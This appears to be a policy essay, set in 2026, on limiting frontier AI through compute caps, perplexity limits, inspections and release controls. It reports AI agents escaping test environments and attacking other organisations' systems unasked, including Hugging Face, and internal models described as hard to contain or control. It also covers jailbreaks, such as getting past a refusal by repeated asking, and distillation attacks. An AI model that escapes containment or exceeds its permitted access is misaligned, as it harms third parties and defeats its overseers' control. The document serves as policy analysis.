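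*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need official approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If an H100 averages half of its top speed of 990 trillion operations a second, it does about 4.3 × 10^19 operations a day (990 × 10^12 × 0.5 × 86,400). At that rate, reaching 10^24 operations takes about 23,400 chip-days, for example 1,000 chips for 23 days or 100 chips for eight months.

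| Size of run (operations) | Chip-days | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 (draft treaty's monitoring starts) | 234 | 15 days | 6 hours | 3 minutes |
| 10^24 (draft treaty's ban starts) | 23,400 | 4 years | 23 days | 6 hours |
| 10^25 (EU threshold) | 234,000 | 40 years | 8 months | 2 days |
| 10^26 (California threshold) | 2.3 million | 400 years | 6 years | 23 days |

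The half-speed assumption is roughly right. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, nearly all of them to train V3, the model it is built on. The formula gives 46 days on V3's 2,048 chips, and DeepSeek reported about 57 days.

A leading developer that runs 100,000 chips for two months performs about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, 260 times the draft's limit. At the draft's 2025 price of roughly $31,000 a chip, the chips alone would cost over $3 billion. With cooling, they would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Few companies can pay for this, those companies depend on a handful of suppliers, and the buildings are visible in satellite images.

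A training run at the draft's limit is much less conspicuous. About 780 chips could finish it in a month, at a cost of about $24 million, and they would draw about as much power as a large office building. If Epoch AI's estimate is right that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about one in 850 of them would be enough.

The draft would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through supply records, electricity use, inspections and informers. A training run on 16 chips would take four years to reach the banned amount of computation but only 15 days to reach the amount that requires monitoring, so the chip limit does little to enforce the monitoring threshold.

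A higher limit would be much easier to check but would allow much more powerful models. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

### How a fixed threshold weakens

Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. According to a 2024 estimate, the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. If so, a training run of 10^24 operations *t* years from now will produce a model as capable as one that would take 3^*t* × 10^24 operations today. To keep the most capable permitted model at today's level, governments would have to lower a limit of 10^24 operations to 10^24 ÷ 3^*t* after *t* years.

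| Years after the limit starts | A 10^24 run matches a run today of | Limit needed to hold ability constant | Chips that do the work of today's 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 0.07 |

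After five years, a run that stayed within the limit would produce a model about as capable as the one from the $3 billion run in the example above. Chips would become harder to police well before that. After two and a half years, a single H100 could do what sixteen do now, and a year later a good gaming card could too. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

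The rate could be higher or lower than three. Progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, almost two years' worth of progress at the usual rate. AI progress overall has also sped up since the estimate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over the last two years it covered as over the two before, though part of that came from more compute. But researchers often need large runs to test an idea, so a cap would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

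A count of training operations also misses some of what makes models capable. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that more *pretraining* (the first long phase, in which a model learns to predict text) was the way to make AI stronger. By then, companies were getting large gains from letting models reason at length before answering, which uses compute after training.

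The Montreal Protocol's first limits also turned out to be too loose, but its members could tighten them quickly. A treaty on AI would need a procedure at least as fast. The draft allows changes to the thresholds, but its executive council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and either could presumably block lowering them.

### Strong demand and no substitute

Users gave up CFCs once other gases did the same job at a modest cost, and most couples who want to avoid a genetic disease can screen embryos instead of editing them. No other technology does what a more capable AI would do, and the closest substitute is existing AI. The draft would let people keep using current models, and it makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Most current customers could therefore keep what they use, but the draft would offer little to investors or generals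 who want what current models cannot do.

Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides AI, whereas DuPont could easily do without its CFC business. Governments also have an interest in AI development. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) lists the growing national stake in having the most capable systems as one reason to keep building them. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of great powers holding back from this kind of technology.

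Frontier AI development takes place in a few companies, which have to obey their governments. This is the one clear way in which AI development is easier to limit than nuclear development. When American officials asked three of these companies in autumn 2026 to pause research on breaking encryption, all three reportedly did. However, the government wanted the pause for its own security, and the pause covered only a small part of the companies' work.

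### The draft treaty's other parts

A limit on compute alone would gradually become ineffective, as the second table shows, so the draft also restricts research. States would prohibit work that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at everything, and work that would make cheating easier to hide. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would check on them through interviews, intelligence and protected whistleblowers. Inspectors would also confirm that monitored training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

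AI development's dependence on people makes limits easier to enforce, because defectors and whistleblowers have exposed what inspectors could not. Vladimir Pasechnik, for example, revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat after defecting to Britain. But AI now does a growing share of AI research, and AI models will not defect. As they take over more of the work, enforcement will depend less on checks on people and more on checks on chips.

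The draft leaves the chips intact, so a state that expelled the AI inspectors would still have its data centres, whereas a state that abandons the Chemical Weapons Convention has to rebuild its arsenal. With 100,000 chips, the state could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 23 days. Other governments would have about three weeks to notice, agree and act, and most need longer than that just to agree. The draft acknowledges this problem and accepts it so that people can go on using existing AI.

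The halt could last decades. It would end once researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and other conditions, still to be settled, had been met. It is therefore formally a moratorium, but its conditions are much harder to meet than those of the recombinant DNA moratorium.

The closest precedent for the draft is probably the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which in practice restricted only the work that satellites could see. The draft's limit on large training runs is similar, but its limits on research would cover laboratory work, which no treaty between rivals has successfully restricted. The Biological Weapons Convention was one attempt, but it had no inspectors and the Soviet Union violated it.

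A year ago, in 2025, the drafters also wrote that their plan would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that delay could make it inadequate.

### The slowdown call of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were among those who agreed, while President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

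Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for pacing frontier AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including some belonging to the company Hugging Face. Amodei thought a more capable swarm might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months.

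He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access their own employees have, that companies in democracies agree to limit the speed of progress, and that democratic governments then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Pacing, as he defined it, does not mean halting training. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

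The usual precedent is the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, which was also written by people doing the work. It asked everyone to stop particular experiments at once, whereas Amodei's essay named none. AI companies also have far more to lose than the biologists had. Agreements among competitors to produce less can break antitrust law, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government help.

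Some companies acted alone. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) described first steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily and suggested principles for a law. One is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

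Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated how long such steps would delay AI development. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. In the group's model, waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and Anthropic's experimental 14-day period would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the estimate for pretraining is probably slightly too low. It is still plausible that the resulting delay would be much shorter than six weeks, because researchers who cannot start one large run can spend the time improving the next. Lifland would rather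 cap the compute that companies devote to AI research.

Congress has begun to consider a similar measure, the SAFE AI Act, which Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they would by then need about a fifth of the operations they need now for the same result.

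The nearest precedent for limiting AI development is American nuclear regulation, which slowed the industry at home while other countries kept building reactors. A few years' delay in American reactors did not worry the Pentagon, but a similar delay in AI would be the main argument against a bill to limit its development.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit on compute weakens as developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. A limit on capability would avoid this problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure for such a limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

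A language model predicts text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a model with a log-perplexity of *L* gave the right token a typical probability of e^−*L*. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the first three figures below, which come from OpenAI's tests. The last column assumes the usual natural logarithms.

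| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A later model that produced groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Small differences in log-perplexity evidently matter a lot, and OpenAI's is now falling fast. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and under five months at the new one.

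Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, which none would cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. OpenAI's leaders backed the idea on 30 November. Constantin noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their models' log-perplexities hard to compare. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 25%. If the word is one token, the log-perplexity is 1.39. If a rival splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50%, it has predicted the word equally well, but its log-perplexity is 0.69. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer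 to a limit than they are. Measuring per character on a shared set of texts would fix this, though OpenAI's published figures come from its own code.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised more serious objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan called perplexity an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures. But perplexity measures only pretraining, not *reinforcement learning*, the second stage, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and developers reward good results. Kaplan argued that a limit based on perplexity would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies to do more reinforcement learning.

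Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), quantified the first of these problems. He estimated how much the benchmark scores of 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026 depended on perplexity and on release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% of the 13.3-point annual rise for the best open-weight models overall. A cap on perplexity would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, and if companies could improve models only through later training, they would put more money into it. Ivanov is unsure whether his result applies to the leading closed models.

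He also gave an absurd example of gaming the measure. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be brilliant. Companies do take advantage of badly chosen measures, as Nvidia did with the H800 and the H20. A government can at least test chips itself, but it would have to rely on a company to report the perplexity of a model that nobody outside had seen.

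Pachocki proposed using perplexity together with other measurements, which would answer part of the criticism. But each added measurement gives people more to argue about when somebody reaches the limit.

### Would rivals comply?

Amodei objects to a full pause mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The draft agreement concedes that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

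Its drafters reply that this is a reason for a global agreement, which the United States and China together could press almost every other country to join. Countries that joined would get security and access to AI for permitted uses, and those that refused would face export controls and sanctions. As a last resort, members would disrupt a forbidden project by other means. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It might work a little better, because a country that uses an AI model over the internet learns less about making one than India learned about nuclear weapons by operating a research reactor.

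The record is much less reassuring about the United States and China. Sanctions and sabotage can restrain a country like Libya, but neither power could safely bomb the other's data centres, so each would have to want the halt for its own sake. The drafters admit that in 2025 neither was worried enough, and their hopes depend on leaders coming to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. If both governments believed that, they would see AI as a weapon that kills the soldiers who fire it rather than a decisive one, and states have been fairly willing to give up weapons of that kind.

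Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is weak evidence that either country would accept a cap, because superpowers have set up hotlines before and kept racing.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about the order of events. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far more than the American lead would allow, whereas Amodei seems to think the risks could become very small with much less delay.

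Their real disagreement is over how long the safety work will take. If a year or two is enough, a slowdown among American companies could be worthwhile even if China never joins. If it takes ten years, a slowdown without China mostly changes who builds the dangerous system. Neither can show how long the work will take, and the case for negotiating now seems stronger the less anyone knows, because talks have few downsides and take years.

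### What inspectors would see

Inspecting data centres could expose secrets, because the same chips may hold a company's model weights, its customers' files and a defence ministry's projects. This conflict between openness and security has caused other agreements to fail. Training is also hard to distinguish from ordinary use, especially reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running a model many times to see what it produces.

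Under the proposal, inspectors would first have continuing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips would show whether someone was training a new model or running an existing one, without revealing anything else. The sensor that American negotiators devised for the 1987 missile treaty served much the same purpose. Nobody has yet shown that the chip devices would withstand a determined government's attempts to fool them.

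Inspections for very large training runs would reveal the least that isn't already known, since satellites show where the biggest data centres are and how fast they grow. A ban on runs of 10^26 operations or more could probably be enforced mostly with satellite images and chip sales records, with few inspectors inside the data centres. With a threshold of 10^24 operations, inspectors would have to account for clusters of a few hundred chips, which would mean checking inside many buildings used for other purposes.

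Verifying limits on research would expose far more of a company's secrets. To confirm that a company used only approved training methods, inspectors would have to learn its methods, which are among the most valuable things it owns. An American company might show them to an American regulator, but it would be much more reluctant to show them to a team that included Chinese officials.

Companies have nevertheless become more open under pressure. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures, accepting that they would show competitors where the company stood, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Kaplan published Anthropic's 12 days later. Anthropic has also begun working with evaluators inside the company, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Such evaluators can establish whether a company keeps its promises to its own government. A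 foreign government would still have to trust that government's word, and the United States and the Soviet Union never trusted each other that far on missiles.

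## Which features of AI help or hinder limits on its release and use?

Limits on release and use are diffusion restrictions, and for AI their success depends mostly on who holds the model weights. While a model stays on its maker's servers, the company can refuse requests, watch for abuse and switch the model off. Once the weights are public, the company can't do any of these things to copies that other people run. Release limits also don't affect models that a company builds and keeps for itself.

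### Models on their makers' servers

Most people use AI over the internet. The model runs on the company's computers, and only the answers are sent to the user. This gives the seller unusual control because it can cut off existing users, whereas DuPont could stop making Freon but could not switch off the refrigerators that already contained it.

In a *staged release*, a developer gives a model to a few trusted users first and widens access later. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it believed could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April it decided not to sell the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix their own flaws first (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). In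 June it extended the offer to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. It added *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for misuse. If a request seems to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, though the classifiers are designed to catch most questions about biology and chemistry, harmless or not. The April partners could use Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking filter. A company can set different rules for different customers of one model only if it runs the model itself.

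The filters can fail. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal *jailbreak*, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. But the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks ruling out jailbreaks is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch. To help catch them, it keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days.

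Three days after the launch, the US government showed that it could also have a model withdrawn. Using export law, it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said that the only way to be sure of complying was to switch off both models for all customers, and it did so. (The American rule that never took effect in 2025 would have controlled exports of weights, whereas this order controlled who could use a model that stayed on Anthropic's servers.)

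The government's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the concern appeared to be a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on rules for future models (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

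So a government can take a leading hosted model off the market within hours, but doing so gives customers who fear sudden withdrawals a good reason to switch to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* noted that such restrictions make open models more attractive, and the Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, within days of the order. Some European lawmakers also called the American power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI.

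### Laws on selling models

Large AI companies have offices, bank accounts and customers that governments can reach, and the EU's AI Act relies on this. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The United States has no comparable federal law, but members of Congress have proposed several. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act,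 which Transformer described in December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

Governments already require approval before new medicines can be sold. This puts the burden of proof on the company and avoids having to withdraw a product that people have come to depend on. The idea also has some support in the AI industry. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

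Unlike a medicine, a model can become more dangerous after approval as people find better ways to use it, so a regulator would have to keep testing it. An approval requirement would also be much less useful against a developer that publishes weights from Beijing, because Americans could still download them.

Current American policy has the same weakness. In June President Trump set up a voluntary scheme in which developers offer models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The scheme does not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, so officials are checking the models that would be easiest to withdraw if something went wrong. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against it.

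### Copies that nobody can recall

Open weights are useful because people can run the model on their own computers without sending data to anybody, adapt it, and rely on it not to change. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that is building speech models for Māori, and East African farmers who use their phones to diagnose disease in cassava leaves offline.

AI models are easy to copy, which makes their spread hard to limit. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has roughly three trillion weights. At one byte each, someone with a one-gigabit home connection could download them in under seven hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights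 can often train the refusals away. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal without retraining the model, by asking again a few times.

Moonshot instead removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal erased only about a sixth of the improvement.

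This is likely because hacking draws on general programming ability. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skills to its coding and reasoning, and Z.ai reports in its notes on a later model, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability developed faster than the company expected during training. Moonshot could not have removed much more of the skill without making the model worse at programming. Someone with the weights could also presumably restore some of the missing material with further training.

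In August, Z.ai chose to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough time to find some problems in a model, but not enough for hospitals and power companies to prepare for it.

Rivals can extract some of a model's secrets by training on its answers, a practice called distillation, even if the model stays on its maker's servers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. Fable 5 has classifiers to detect such attempts, but a company with millions of customers cannot easily tell which of them are collecting training data.

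The number of users also makes ordinary misuse hard to find. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If one in a million of them were planning something dangerous, there would be 1,200 such users. A filter that caught them all but also flagged one harmless user in 10,000 would flag about 120,000 harmless users, roughly a hundred for each dangerous one. A company can easily send every flagged user to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, but banning them or calling the police would do more harm to the harmless ones.

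### How far behind the open models are

How much a release limit achieves depends on how soon people can download something equally capable. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) compared models on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day each day since.

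The 64-day figure is more useful for judging release limits because it measures how long that level of ability was available only from companies that could monitor its use. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December.

Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists a separate result for hacking. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, has compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models.

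| Measurement | Ability | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on long attacks |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |

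How far open models appear to lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones, probably because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. It is also unclear whether open models are further behind on hacking than in general. AISI finds that the hacking gap, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, has narrowed. But it measured this before open models had much time to match the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

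### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, calls this gap an *adaptation buffer*, a period when people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that governments should try to use the buffer well instead of trying to stop dangerous abilities from ever spreading.

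Toner argues that the best model of the day gets more expensive to train, but matching any particular model gets cheaper every year. Chip controls can therefore slow a rival that wants the best model, but they cannot permanently deny someone a model with a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

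A rough calculation shows how long such a buffer might last. If the cost of reaching a given ability falls by a factor *f* each year, someone with a budget *b* can afford to train a model that first cost *C* after

ln(*C*/*b*) / ln(*f*) years

If training costs fall threefold a year (*f* = 3, the rate used earlier for algorithms), a model that first cost $100 million would cost $10 million after 2.1 years and $1 million after 4.2 years. A terrorist group would have to wait a long time before it could afford to train its own.

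In practice, it only has to wait until a company that can already afford the training publishes the weights, which takes months. The buffer therefore depends mainly on decisions by a few open-weight developers. If Moonshot, Z.ai and their closest rivals each waited six months before publishing, a 64-day buffer would grow to about eight months. Toner supports such delays. She also thinks better forecasts can lengthen the buffer, because learning of a danger six months earlier helps society as much as postponing it by six months.

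Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt so far to use a buffer. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company said progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and fix them. Fixing has been much slower. A review by the security firm VulnCheck, reported by Infosecurity Magazine in November, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. The ledger may miss some fixes, but the difference is very large.

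According to AISI's figures, open models should have matched Mythos Preview sometime between August and November 2026, unless its jump in capability was unusually hard to copy. Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers will have to write more fixes and deliver them faster.

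### Resilience or non-proliferation

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Toner. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that governments should generally choose resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, over non-proliferation. They think non-proliferation is infeasible because the knowledge needed to build AI is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that it would leave society dependent on a few models and companies, so that one leak or shared weakness could do a lot of damage, while defenders outside those companies would have less access to AI.

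They use phishing to explain why they put little faith in safeguards inside the model. A fraudulent email from a "bank" can look just like a real one, and the model that writes it has no information about who will send it or why. Email filters and browsers have access to more of the context, so they are a better place to stop the fraud.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear non-proliferation was somewhat enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Training a leading AI model is similarly limited by the supply of chips, but copying the finished model is not.

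*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability that has already spread to a given extent. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or repair the damage afterwards. For an attack on a hospital's computers, that could mean identity checks on customers of the most capable models, faster security updates, and paper records to fall back on. The paper treats adaptation as a complement to limits on AI.

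The July attack on the AI company Hugging Face is an argument for spreading capable models widely. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. A guarded model like Fable 5 might well have passed some of Hugging Face's requests to a weaker model. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk management, thinks Hugging Face's chief executive overstates the benefit of wide access. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

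That objection is a good one, and much stronger for biology than for software. A company can send an update to a billion phones overnight, but even a quick vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Resilience seems adequate for phishing and probably for much hacking. For engineered viruses, a few extra months to prepare could matter a lot, which is a reason to keep some limits on release even if they eventually fail.

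Toner accepts that her approach may not be enough if progress is very fast, and she does not apply it to the danger that people lose control of AI. People cannot fix society's weaknesses against a system that is better than they are at finding them. Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried because they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Much of the disagreement about resilience is about speed, and the events of 2026 fit better with the expectation that AI's abilities would improve quickly.

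### Models that stay inside the laboratory

A rule that applies only at release doesn't cover a company's internal use of a model, which may already be writing the company's code and running experiments. Requiring approval before release could make this worse. If a regulator took six months to decide on a model, the company could spend those months using it to build the next one, while outsiders without access would have less chance to learn what was coming.

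The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. Its preamble also excuses models that companies use only internally, provided that this does not affect people's rights. These exemptions leave a gap, because AI agents can cause harm during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers think the research exemption places such tests outside the law.

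The exemption is narrower than that suggests, because it excludes testing in real-world conditions. That exclusion is hard to apply to an agent that escapes, because the Act was written for planned trials and the agent was not supposed to be in the real world. The Commission may soon have to take a position, as Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

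In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their best internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

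OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Anthropic is right about internal models, since the agents that hacked other organisations escaped from tests and did harm without any customers. Thieves could also steal an internal model's weights.

Rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query, so keeping a model internal should delay open-weight copies. But it also denies the model to defenders and keeps the public from knowing how far ahead the frontier is. Raschka's figure of 93 days counts only from the best closed model that people could buy, so the gap between open models and the laboratories' best work is probably longer. Society can use that extra time only if the companies tell somebody what their models can do.

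A staged release like that of Mythos Preview keeps most of the advantage, because defenders get the model early and only a few carefully chosen organisations can query it. It still depends on the company's judgement of when to start and whom to trust. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wants a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies, who could see a model before anyone decides whether to release it.
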